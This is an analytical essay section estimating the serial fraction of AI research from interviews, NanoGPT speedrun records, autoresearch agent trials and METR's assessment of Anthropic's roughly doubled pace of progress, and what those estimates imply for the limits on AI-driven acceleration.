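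Liang treats insights as a chain and sees a stricter limit, where extra AI systems can help with tuning settings, scaling experiments and optimizing code, but not with finding new architectures or training methods. This is probably too strong, because extra systems can at least test several proposed architectures at once.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, consider explosive growth more likely. They model research in several sectors, where advances in one help the others and higher economic output funds more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. This answers worries about tasks AI can't yet do well, but an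 automated task may still have to wait for another task's result.

Trammell seems right that the power law must fail for a large enough number of researchers, since otherwise any research project could finish in minutes. The power law could still be a good approximation for ten or a hundred times today's number. The argument shows that P is finite, but not whether the ceiling is five or five thousand times today's pace.

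### A ceiling that rises

A ceiling on today's speed need not hold in the future. Trammell notes that engineers with better tools, such as better robots, might redesign and rebuild the factory much more quickly. But developing those tools also takes research, which has its own limits on parallel work, so the ceiling can rise only as fast as that research progresses.

Tadepalli models another ceiling, which applies when AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labor, research capacity can't exceed (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the people could do alone, where s is the share of tasks AI can do and σ now measures how well tasks can substitute for each other. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the ceiling rises from about 370 when AI can do 90 percent of the tasks to about 130,000 when it can do 99 percent. If tasks could not substitute for each other at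 all, the ceilings would be 10 and 100, as under Amdahl's law.

In Tadepalli's simulations, this ceiling usually rises fast enough to permit an explosion, and slow gains in the efficiency of AI labor prevent one more often than the ceiling does. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the runs. But the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it doesn't cover limits from scarce experiment compute. It also has no chain of dependent experiments.

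Ord deals with such chains more directly, through what he calls the generation time, which is the length of one round of the feedback loop in which an AI system helps to build a better successor. A laboratory at its ceiling can't shorten this time by adding researchers, but the new system might shorten it by thinking faster or taking less time to train.

Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If the speed of computers doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on them do all the work of the next doubling, that doubling takes one year. The one after takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord shows that capability can become infinite by a finite date even if every generation adds the same fixed amount, as long as the time each generation takes shrinks toward zero fast enough. If that time cannot fall below some minimum,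 capability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. But research could still speed up dramatically if they fell a long way before reaching a minimum. Suppose a laboratory's first generation takes 12 months, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, until they reach a minimum of one month. The laboratory completes 12 generations in the first four years and 48 in the next four. If every generation took 12 months, it would complete only four in each period.

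A minimum generation time does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. In one of Ord's examples, each generation adds the square of its capability. Starting from 10, capability rises to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million, which is faster than exponential growth even if every generation takes a year.

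## Estimating the serial fraction from interviews, records and trials with AI agents

Anyone who estimates a serial fraction has to specify the goal, the tasks that lead to it, the kind of help that arrives, and whether the supply of chips also grows. Even in the A-to-H project, changing nearly any of these changes the serial fraction.

| Help and circumstances | Days without the help | Days with unlimited help | Serial fraction |
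|---|---|---|---|
| Copies added to one worker | 51 | 27 | 53% |
| Copies added to one worker, project ends with the second analysis | 41 | 17 | 41% |
| Copies added to one worker, chips for only five small runs at a time | 51 | 30 | 59% |
| Copies added to one worker, even chance of repeating the medium run | 58 | 34 | 59% |
| Faster thinking for twenty workers | 27 | 17 | 63% |
| Copies added to twenty workers | 27 | 27 | 100% |

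Real research projects rarely have such a graph. The available estimates of the serial fraction come from asking researchers, studying public records of progress, and watching AI agents work on a research problem.

### Guesses from five researchers

Forethought held its interviews in March 2024. Each interviewee picked one of their own projects that had lasted at least a month and estimated how long it would have taken with 30 copies of every employee thinking at 30 times human speed. They also estimated how soon their company would make the progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years, though some answered for other periods. The hypothetical copies ran on additional chips, so they didn't use any of the chips needed for experiments.

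| Researcher | Speedup of own project | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 over 3 years, 2 to 2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 over 5 years |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly 35 or more | 20 over 60 years |
| 4 | 10 | 10 over 3 years, 2.5 to 3.3 over 10 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 over 3 years, 5 to 10 over 10 |

Forethought summarizes the last column as 2 to 20 times today's pace, although the lowest figure is 1.5. For 900 times the labor, the Karp–Flatt formula gives a serial fraction of 67 percent at a speedup of 1.5 and 5 percent at a speedup of 20. If the copies added nothing and only the thirtyfold thinking speed counted, a speedup of 20 would imply a serial fraction of less than 2 percent.

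These fractions apply to copies and speed together. They also account for any gains from the copies choosing better experiments, so they should be lower than the share of time researchers spend waiting for experiments today.

The arguments for a small speedup were mostly about compute. One interviewee said that experiments already wait for available chips, so extra thinking would not help enormously. This delay comes from a shortage of chips rather than a dependency between experiments. An interviewee also argued that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another feared that the copies would slow each other down by reviewing each other's code.

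Other interviewees expected more. One guessed that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the copies would run more of those. Another thought that companies waste a lot of effort through poor communication and projects of doubtful value, and that a company of AI workers might avoid this waste. But this person also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which happen despite the waste. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular use, needs few chips, so copies could do much more of it.

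The interviewees' estimates are rough. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take 0.3 years and all ten years' worth to take 3 to 4. That leaves 2.7 to 3.7 years for the last seven years' worth, a speedup of only 1.9 to 2.6. The lower speedup could be because easy improvements run out, as one interviewee predicted. Researcher 5 expected three years' worth of progress to take one year and ten years' worth to take one or two, but the lower figure leaves no time for the last seven years' worth.

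The interviewees' estimates for particular sources of speed also multiply to more than their totals. Researcher 3 expected a factor of 2 to 5 from avoiding bugs, 2 to 4 from better experiment design, 10 from smaller experiments and 10 to 100 from better allocation of people and chips. These multiply to at least 400, far above even the more optimistic figure for the researcher's own project. Researcher 1's four gains multiply to 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the whole project. Either the gains overlap a great deal or the guesses are inconsistent.

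Forethought found its five interviewees through professional contacts and thinks they mainly represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Their answers can show how widely informed opinion varied in early 2024, but they are weak evidence about where the truth lies within that range. They also date from before AI agents did much of the work.

### How researchers spend their hours

People need less imagination to answer questions about their present work. Eight researchers and engineers described their tasks, which Owen sorted into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, along with communication and studying other people's work. Designing an experiment includes writing and debugging its code.

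One participant said that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments would take over 60 percent of their working time. Another thought the same AI would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". A third put debugging at about 70 percent of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Owen calls such estimates approximate and speculative.

Speedup estimates can be wrong if they treat a share of working hours as a share of the project's duration. Cutting the duration by 60 percent would make the project 2.5 times as fast, and saving two days out of 60 would make it 3 percent faster, but saving the same share of working hours may not have the same effect. A researcher who starts a three-day run and turns to other work may spend no hours on the run, yet the project still has to wait for it. If some of the coding happens during that wait, automating that coding saves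 hours without producing the result any sooner.

One of Owen's participants kept a large spreadsheet with a timetable of planned training jobs. A project like that can wait for the cluster as well as for the researcher, and a count of hours would not show this. Handing over the coding may also have a drawback. A participant who was skeptical about automation said writing the code for a new idea is part of understanding it, and helps later when something goes wrong.

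Owen suggests recording researchers' screens to get better figures. The recordings would show how people spend their hours, but someone would also have to note what each task had been waiting for to find the serial fraction.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Training ends when the model's error in predicting unseen web text falls to a fixed value. The goal and the hardware stay the same, so each record is a clear step of progress. According to *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), nearly 100 records since May 2024 had cut the time from 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds. Brunborg's own entry in October 2026 cut it to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast as at the start.

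On average, a new record appeared about every nine days. A training run never took more than 45 minutes, so waiting for runs can explain little of that interval. Contributors spent most of it thinking, coding or doing something else. The speedrun's balance of thinking time and experiment time is therefore very different from that of a project with month-long runs, although it has produced methods that large models use, such as Muon, a way of updating a model's parameters that developers adopted for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

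Ten consecutive records from 2026 reduced the time from 84.4 to 67.8 seconds. In the table below, a dependency means that a change would have made no sense, or would probably not have occurred to anyone, without an earlier change.

| Record | Change | Time afterwards | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extra connections between layers (MUDD) | 81.8 s | nothing earlier |
| 2 | A variant of attention (XSA) | 81.2 s | nothing earlier |
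| 3 | A trick for the lookup table of token pairs | 79.7 s | the lookup table, added before this stretch |
| 4 | 8-bit numbers for one matrix in each layer | 79.2 s | perhaps an older use of 8-bit numbers |
| 5 | Gates for MUDD, and another variant of attention (DCMHA) | 76.3 s | record 1, for the gates only |
| 6 | A faster way to calculate XSA | 76.0 s | record 2 |
| 7 | Faster code for one step in each layer | 75.4 s | older code for that step |
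| 8 | An additional prediction task during training | 74.6 s | nothing earlier |
| 9 | 8-bit numbers for a second matrix | 73.8 s | probably record 4 |
| 10 | 8-bit numbers in more places, smaller attention matrices | 67.8 s | probably record 9 |

The longest chain of dependent changes in the stretch runs from record 4 to record 9 to record 10. If each change took equally long, the serial fraction for added copies would be 3/10. These dependencies are judgments based on short descriptions of the changes, and the contributors might judge some of them differently.

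The records form a sequence because of the contest's rules. A new entry must beat the latest time, so contributors start from the latest code whether or not their idea needs it. Treating each record as dependent on the one before it would give a chain of ten and a serial fraction of 100 percent, whether or not the ideas depend on each other. TMTPost's *彩云科技：AI团队两次刷新大模型训练速度世界纪录* reports that the Chinese company Caiyun Technology contributed both MUDD and DCMHA, and had published DCMHA in 2024 and MUDD in 2025. DCMHA entered the record after MUDD despite being published first, so that order can't reflect a need for MUDD before DCMHA.

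Much of the earlier progress was similar. In an April analysis, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records, submitted by 36 contributors by March, by where their ideas came from. Together, the records made training 31 times as fast. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas for a 3.0-fold speedup, and ideas invented for the speedrun for a 1.6-fold speedup. Measured in doublings of speed, more than half of the progress came from ideas that already existed in usable form.

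Some of these ideas depended on work outside the contest. The twelfth record gained 30 percent by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming attention. Nobody could have adopted it before its release, so a full dependency graph would need arrows from outside work. This dependence also means that the calendar time between two records can't be read as the time their authors needed.

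A record isn't a natural unit of work either. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists four submissions for one idea, a changing limit on how far back attention looks, and credits it with saving about four seconds. The record that cut the time from 67.6 seconds to 39.9 combined at least six changes. Splitting or merging records would change the length of the longest chain and the total number of records, even though the research stayed the same.

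Brunborg's latest record shows that a long sequence of records may be a poor guide to the shortest route. The contest's CPUs had been mostly idle during training, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow which sequences in the training text, and gave the model the most common continuations as hints. This cut the training time by 83 percent, slightly more than the combined reduction from all the other records since the start of 2025. The basic idea depended on few of those records, though they surely contributed to the final time of 6.7 seconds. Measuring how much they contributed would require adding the hints to the January 2025 code.

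### Missing failures and citation chains

METR points out that the speedrun's history contains only the ideas that worked. It may omit many failed attempts. Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets an AI agent edit the training code of a small model, train it for five minutes and keep the change if the model improves. When Red Hat (2026) used it without human intervention, the agent ran 198 experiments and kept 29 changes, about one in seven.

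Suppose each of the ten records above also took seven attempts, for a total of 70. If contributors had made the seven attempts at the same time, the longest chain would still be three attempts long, and the serial fraction would be 4 percent. If they had needed each result before making the next attempt, the chain would be 21 attempts long. The serial fraction would still be 30 percent, but the research would have taken seven times as long.

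Failures can also connect records that look independent. Perhaps someone tried 8-bit numbers in the new gates of record 5, failed, and learned how to use them in record 9. The longest chain would then run through records 1, 5, 9 and 10, and the serial fraction would rise to 40 percent. A history that omits failures leaves out such links, so its chains are probably too short, whereas inferring dependence from the order of the records makes them too long.

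Even the contributors may misunderstand their own failures. An AI agent called Station found that compiled code had ignored one of the speedrun's settings for months. Anyone who changed that setting in that time and saw no improvement would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The amount of work behind the records is easier to estimate than its order. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 percent improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labor. At that rate, the ten records would represent about $54,000 of labor. This helps estimate the total work, but finding the span would still require knowing which hours of work depended on which results.

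Citation chains are a cruder version of the same method. The analyst finds the longest series of papers in which each cites the one before, and compares its length with the total number of papers. A citation may acknowledge a rival, describe the history of a problem or provide a comparison, so it is poor evidence that one piece of work needed the other. For example, "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, cites work on recurrent networks, although the Transformer contains none. Citation chains also omit most failures and anything companies keep secret. And since a paper normally cites only work that has already appeared, a field that publishes faster can build longer chains in the same number of years, even if its ideas depend on each other no more than before.

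### Giving agents more chips

Trammell proposes to measure the effect of extra researchers directly. Experimenters would give increasingly large populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure each population's progress over a fixed period. They could then see at what size additional agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools.

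Such an experiment must distinguish two kinds of diminishing returns, as Trammell notes. Progress may slow because the agents work in parallel, or because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Running each population for the same period doesn't fully separate these, since a larger population gets further and reaches the harder improvements sooner. The experimenters could also record how long each population takes to reach the same score. The ratio of these times is the speedup in Amdahl's law. They would also have to decide whether to add chips with each new agent. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a plateau might only mean that agents were waiting for chips.

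The closest trials so far vary the number of chips but use only one agent. SkyPilot, an open-source project for running jobs on many clusters, gave Claude Code 16 chips for autoresearch instead of the usual one. The agent submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours, about 700 of which produced valid results, and reduced the model's prediction error by 2.87 percent. The session cost less than $300, including about $9 for the agent.

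One chip runs about ten experiments an hour, and the 16 chips ran about 90. From these rates, SkyPilot calculated that a single chip would have needed 72 hours to reach the same score, nine times as long as the 16 chips took. For a speedup of 9 with 16 chips, the Karp–Flatt formula gives a serial fraction of 5 percent.

That figure measures how busy the chips were, not how much the experiments depended on one another. SkyPilot did not run the search on one chip but assumed that a one-chip search would have consisted of the same experiments. Fully used, the 16 chips would have run 160 experiments an hour instead of 90. Some of the lost time may have come from real dependencies, because the agent often launched 10 to 13 runs together and used their results to choose the next ones. Job startup and crashes may also have contributed.

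A real search on one chip could have gone better or worse than SkyPilot assumed. The agent might have needed fewer experiments, because it would have learned from every result before choosing the next one. With half as many, the speedup from 16 chips would have been only 4.5 and the serial fraction 17 percent. But SkyPilot thinks a one-chip agent might have missed the largest single improvement, a wider model. Testing six widths at once showed the trend immediately, whereas an agent that tried one slightly wider model and saw no gain might have stopped testing width. If the one-chip search had needed twice as many experiments, the speedup would have been 18 and the formula would give a negative serial fraction, a sign that the two searches did different work.

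The number of rounds gives another estimate. An experiment took about six minutes including preparation, so a chip could run at most 80 in succession in eight hours. If each of those 80 needed the previous one's result, the longest chain would contain 80 of the 910 experiments, or 9 percent. The true chain was probably shorter. SkyPilot divides the search into five phases: setting the usual training options, widening the model, adjusting the options again for the wider model, tuning the optimizer, and trying combinations. If experiments had depended only on results from earlier phases, five rounds would have been enough, equal to about half a percent of the number of experiments. This estimate is optimistic because the agent had not planned the phases in advance and also used results within them.

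The same setup has a very different serial fraction when only the agent's thinking gets faster. On one chip, the agent spends about half a minute editing the code, five minutes waiting for the run, and another half minute reading the result and planning. Instant thinking would save one of the six minutes, so the serial fraction is 83 percent and the speedup is at most 1.2. An agent that thinks better could exceed that limit only by needing fewer experiments.

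SkyPilot's results also illustrate why Trammell wants to separate the two kinds of diminishing returns. The agent made three quarters of its total gain in the first 200 or so experiments, which cut the error by 2.2 percent. Red Hat's agent cut it by 2.3 percent with its 198 experiments. SkyPilot's next 700 experiments added only about 0.7 percentage points, probably mainly because the easy improvements had run out. Someone who compared only the final gains might instead conclude that parallel experiments are nearly useless.

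Two smaller trials provide less evidence about dependence. In one, by the cloud computing company Modal, an agent ran 67 experiments in three rounds: about 40 settings at once in 36 minutes, then 23 experiments around the best of them, and finally 4 more ambitious ones. The number of rounds isn't enough to estimate the serial fraction, because the Karp–Flatt formula needs the time the same search takes on one chip. VESSL AI's *Don't tie a GPU to your agent* reports that parallel jobs made autoresearch four times as fast at the same cost. That speedup fits any serial fraction from zero, if four jobs ran at once, to nearly 25 percent, if a great many did.

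### Longer runs by different agents

Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power and tools for training models, has run agents for much longer. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two agents, one based on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.7. They worked on a version of the speedrun in which contestants try to reduce the number of training steps instead of the time, and may change little beyond the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the model's parameters. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running 42 chips around the clock for the two weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

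The company then carried out 153 runs with 18 models, giving each run eight chips, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows that Claude Fable 5 went from 3,290 steps to 3,010 within a day and 2,726 after 8.7 days, while the human record had fallen to 2,600. Fable 5 made about half of its progress in the first day. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963 experiments to Fable 5's 811 but got only to 3,042 steps. At least in this comparison, the choice of experiments mattered more than their number.

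The published results compare different models and lengths of time, with each run's chip budget held fixed. They don't compare one agent with several, so the Karp–Flatt formula doesn't apply. But Prime Intellect ran each model eight or nine times on average, so someone could measure how much sooner the best of eight runs reaches a given number of steps than a typical run does. That would show how much eight agents gain without communicating, and a team that shared its results should usually do better. It would be an easy first version of Trammell's experiment, though with eight times the chips as well as eight times the agents.

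All these trials also tested agents that can't yet replace a research staff. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) provisionally concludes that it can't, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. More capable agents might divide a problem in ways that these ones can't, or find a shortcut that makes the search unnecessary, as Brunborg did.

### What each method measured

The results below differ in their goals, the kind of help and what they count, so averaging them would be meaningless.

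| Method | Quantity measured | Range found |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's interviews | Expected speedup of AI progress with 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, and compute growing as usual | 1.5 to 20; serial fraction 67% to 5% |
| Owen's 2024 interviews | Share of a researcher's hours that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments would save | a few percent or less, up to 60% |
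| Ten NanoGPT records | Longest dependent chain as a share of all changes | about 30%; 4% to 40% under different assumptions about failures |
| SkyPilot, 16 chips compared with a simulated single chip | Experiments per hour | 9 times as many; apparent serial fraction 5% |
| SkyPilot, rounds of experiments | Longest possible chain as a share of all experiments | 0.5% to 9% |
| SkyPilot, cycle on one chip | Share of the time that faster thinking can't shorten | 83% |
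| VESSL AI, parallel jobs | Speedup of an autoresearch session | 4; serial fraction 0% to 25% |
| Prime Intellect, Claude Fable 5 | Share of the progress over 8.7 days that the agent made on the first day | 50%; no serial fraction |

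## What measured speedups at AI companies imply

A measurement from inside a working AI company would be more informative than small contests and interviews. The Karp–Flatt formula could give a serial fraction for the company's whole research program from how much AI multiplies what its researchers get done and how much faster its models improve as a result. By November 2026 there were rough estimates of both for Anthropic.

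### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also reviewed employee surveys and the performance of unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free.

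METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore make a given gain on the index in about half the time, which is a speedup in Amdahl's sense.

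Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this gap may exist because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

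METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes contributed to the faster pace in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, both of which are needed to estimate the serial fraction. METR reports no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the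 next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis behind that statement is redacted.

Anthropic itself provides some support for a figure near 2. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was accelerating its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

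The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thinks the newer internal models rule out the possibility that capability jumped once, with Anthropic's model Mythos, and otherwise improved at the usual rate, though the public models alone would be consistent with that.

### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

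Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about itself a few weeks earlier. Its safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some components of the work with humans still involved.

If the pace did not change, the Karp–Flatt formula gives a serial fraction of 100 percent, whatever the labor uplift was. But a laboratory can easily overlook a small speedup. If AI had doubled what DeepMind's researchers get done and progress had become 10 percent faster without anyone noticing, the serial fraction would be 82 percent. The finding still suggests that AI can take over parts of a laboratory's research without much effect on its pace, as one would expect if the projects were not waiting for those parts. Google and METR may not have measured the pace in the same way, so their results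 don't show that AI helps Anthropic twice as much as it helps Google DeepMind.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

METR's figure describes the pace of progress, and a serial fraction also requires the labor uplift. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the uplift from the pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

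1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because better algorithms make each unit of it go further. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast to double the total pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
2. Better algorithms require both labor and experiment compute. In a Cobb–Douglas model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labor.
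3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and new chips used to make up for this at the old pace, but the new pace requires labor to grow faster too. The uplift must keep rising just to maintain the pace, and after several months Cotra thinks it may have reached about 10.

The factors in the first step depend on how much of the earlier progress came from algorithms. If half did, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total rate of progress to double, since 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If two thirds did, they have to improve only 2.5 times as fast.

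Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that it fits informal statements by Anthropic's staff that internal models now give them an uplift of about 12. This agreement gives the result some support, but there are reasons to think 12 is too high. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey about the use of a model provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

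Counts of output have a similar weakness. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a post listed among METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses the same figure and standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents alone more than double what an Anthropic researcher gets done. The uplift could therefore be anywhere between 2 and 12, and the serial fraction varies a lot over that range.

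### Ten days in one

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, so that they think, read, speak and type ten times as fast. Ten times the staff would be worth much less, because ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work as one. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same acceleration.

If the parallelization exponent λ is 0.6, a company needs 46 times the staff to match a tenfold gain in everyone's speed, and if λ is 0.4, it needs 316 times.

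Greenblatt gives a stricter definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. AI provides a "4x serial labor acceleration" if the company would value having it exactly as much as having no AI but technical employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. When Anthropic suggested a fourfold gain in productivity, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that its models had reached that level.

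The definition matters because much of the help from AI comes from copies working in parallel. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. A researcher who counts ten answers that arrive together as an uplift of 10 overstates the uplift under Greenblatt's definition, unless the questions were independent.

### Fitting a ceiling and a power law

Neither METR nor Cotra fits Amdahl's law to these numbers, but it takes one line. For an overall speedup of 2 and a labor uplift of 12,

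f = (1/2 − 1/12)/(1 − 1/12) = 5/11, or about 45 percent

Here f is the share of the original time that AI's help to researchers did not shorten. If f stayed the same, progress could never be more than 2.2 times as fast as before AI, and Anthropic would already have reached 91 percent of that limit.

A power law can also fit the same two numbers. Twelve raised to the power 0.28 is 2, so the speed of progress might grow as the uplift raised to the power 0.28. Progress would then be 3.6 times as fast at an uplift of 100, and its speed would have no upper limit. The table shows how both results change with the inputs.

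| Overall speedup | Labor uplift | Serial fraction | Ceiling under Amdahl's law | Fitted exponent | Power law's speedup at an uplift of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 45% | 2.2 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 3.0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 17% | 6.0 | 0.76 | 33 |
| 1.8 | 12 | 52% | 1.9 | 0.24 | 3.0 |
| 1.3 | 12 | 75% | 1.3 | 0.11 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 27% | 3.7 | 0.44 | 7.7 |

The row with a speedup of 1.8 counts only AI's contribution, if METR's 80 percent means 80 percent of the extra pace. The rows otherwise stay within the range allowed by METR's figures and the uplift estimates, yet the ceiling still varies from 1.3 to 6. If staff overestimate the uplift, research looks more serial than it is. With a true uplift of 4 rather than 12, the pace of progress, already doubled, could still rise by up to another 50 percent.

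Cotra's figure of 10 should not go into this calculation, because Cotra derived it from METR's speedup by assuming a square-root law, under which there is no ceiling. The figure would give a serial fraction of 44 percent, but that would not be a confirmation, even though it looks like one. Only an independent estimate of the uplift, such as the staff's, can be evidence about which law is right.

Under a square-root law, an uplift of 100 would give a speedup of 10, but an uplift of 12 would give 3.5, well above what METR measured. Cotra's model avoids this contradiction by applying the square root only to algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and now improve 3.5 times as fast, total progress is 2.2 times as fast as before, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Likewise, an uplift of 100 would make total progress 5.5 times as fast. The public numbers therefore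 fit both a model in which progress can never exceed 2.2 times the old pace and one in which it could soon be several times faster than now.

### What the 45 percent contains

Experiments that have to run one after another are only one of several things that can keep progress from speeding up in proportion to labor. So even if both inputs were exact, 45 percent would not be the share of time Anthropic spends on such experiments.

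One of them is the growth of training compute, which improves models even if researchers learn nothing new. Researchers don't wait for this growth, and it doesn't limit how fast algorithms can improve. If algorithms now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast with an uplift of 12, the serial fraction for work on algorithms alone is 27 to 35 percent, and that work could become at most 2.9 to 3.7 times as fast. The ceiling on total progress rises only from 2.2 to about 2.3.

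The 45 percent also includes tasks that AI does badly. Staff who report an uplift of 12 may be thinking of the work they use AI for and forgetting decisions, meetings and reviews that take as long as before. The part of the 45 percent made up of tasks AI does badly should shrink as models improve, so a ceiling calculated from today's numbers is not a forecast. For the same reason, Newman's objection to *AI 2027* didn't apply to systems that can do everything.

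The rest is experiments. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that faster engineers can prepare tests and fix bugs in hours instead of days, but that checking an idea still takes cluster time, power and clean data, so speeding up labor only moves the bottleneck to hardware and verification. The bottleneck probably does shift in that direction, and one of the researchers METR interviewed reported no longer being held up by code, only by ideas and compute. But the argument doesn't separate a shortage of chips, which money can relieve, from the delay when one run has to wait for another's results, which more money often won't shorten.

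METR's statement about bottlenecks is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 2.2. If Anthropic had already reached 91 percent of its maximum pace, a bottleneck should be visible, but METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration within a year. Perhaps the staff's estimate of 12 is too high, or the serial share is shrinking quickly. METR could also have missed a bottleneck, like the evaluation in the A-to-H project, that will appear only when other tasks get faster.

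### How much came from research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of it to compute for experiments and argues that AI accounts for less than 50 percent.

The argument uses a model from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

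Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. Each chip then becomes more useful, because there are more good ideas to test on it. Since the exponents add up to 1, the company does best to increase research compute by the same factor K, provided the price per chip stays the same however many it uses. Progress then accelerates by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Measured in doublings, 55 percent of the gain is due to labor and 45 percent to compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, accordingly attributes 44 points of METR's 80 percent to AI and 36 to research compute, leaving the other 20 percent unexplained.

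Tadepalli infers this growth in research compute from what a sensible company would do. METR's public findings neither confirm nor rule out the growth. METR reported that it expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes as a sign that Anthropic can assign more chips to research.

The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. To get more research compute, a company must buy chips or take them from training and paying customers, and each additional chip probably costs it more than the last. AI's share would return to 80 percent if that cost rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute. If labor and compute are hard to substitute for each other, as the staff's remarks suggest, the share would stay below 75 percent even if the cost quadrupled with each doubling.

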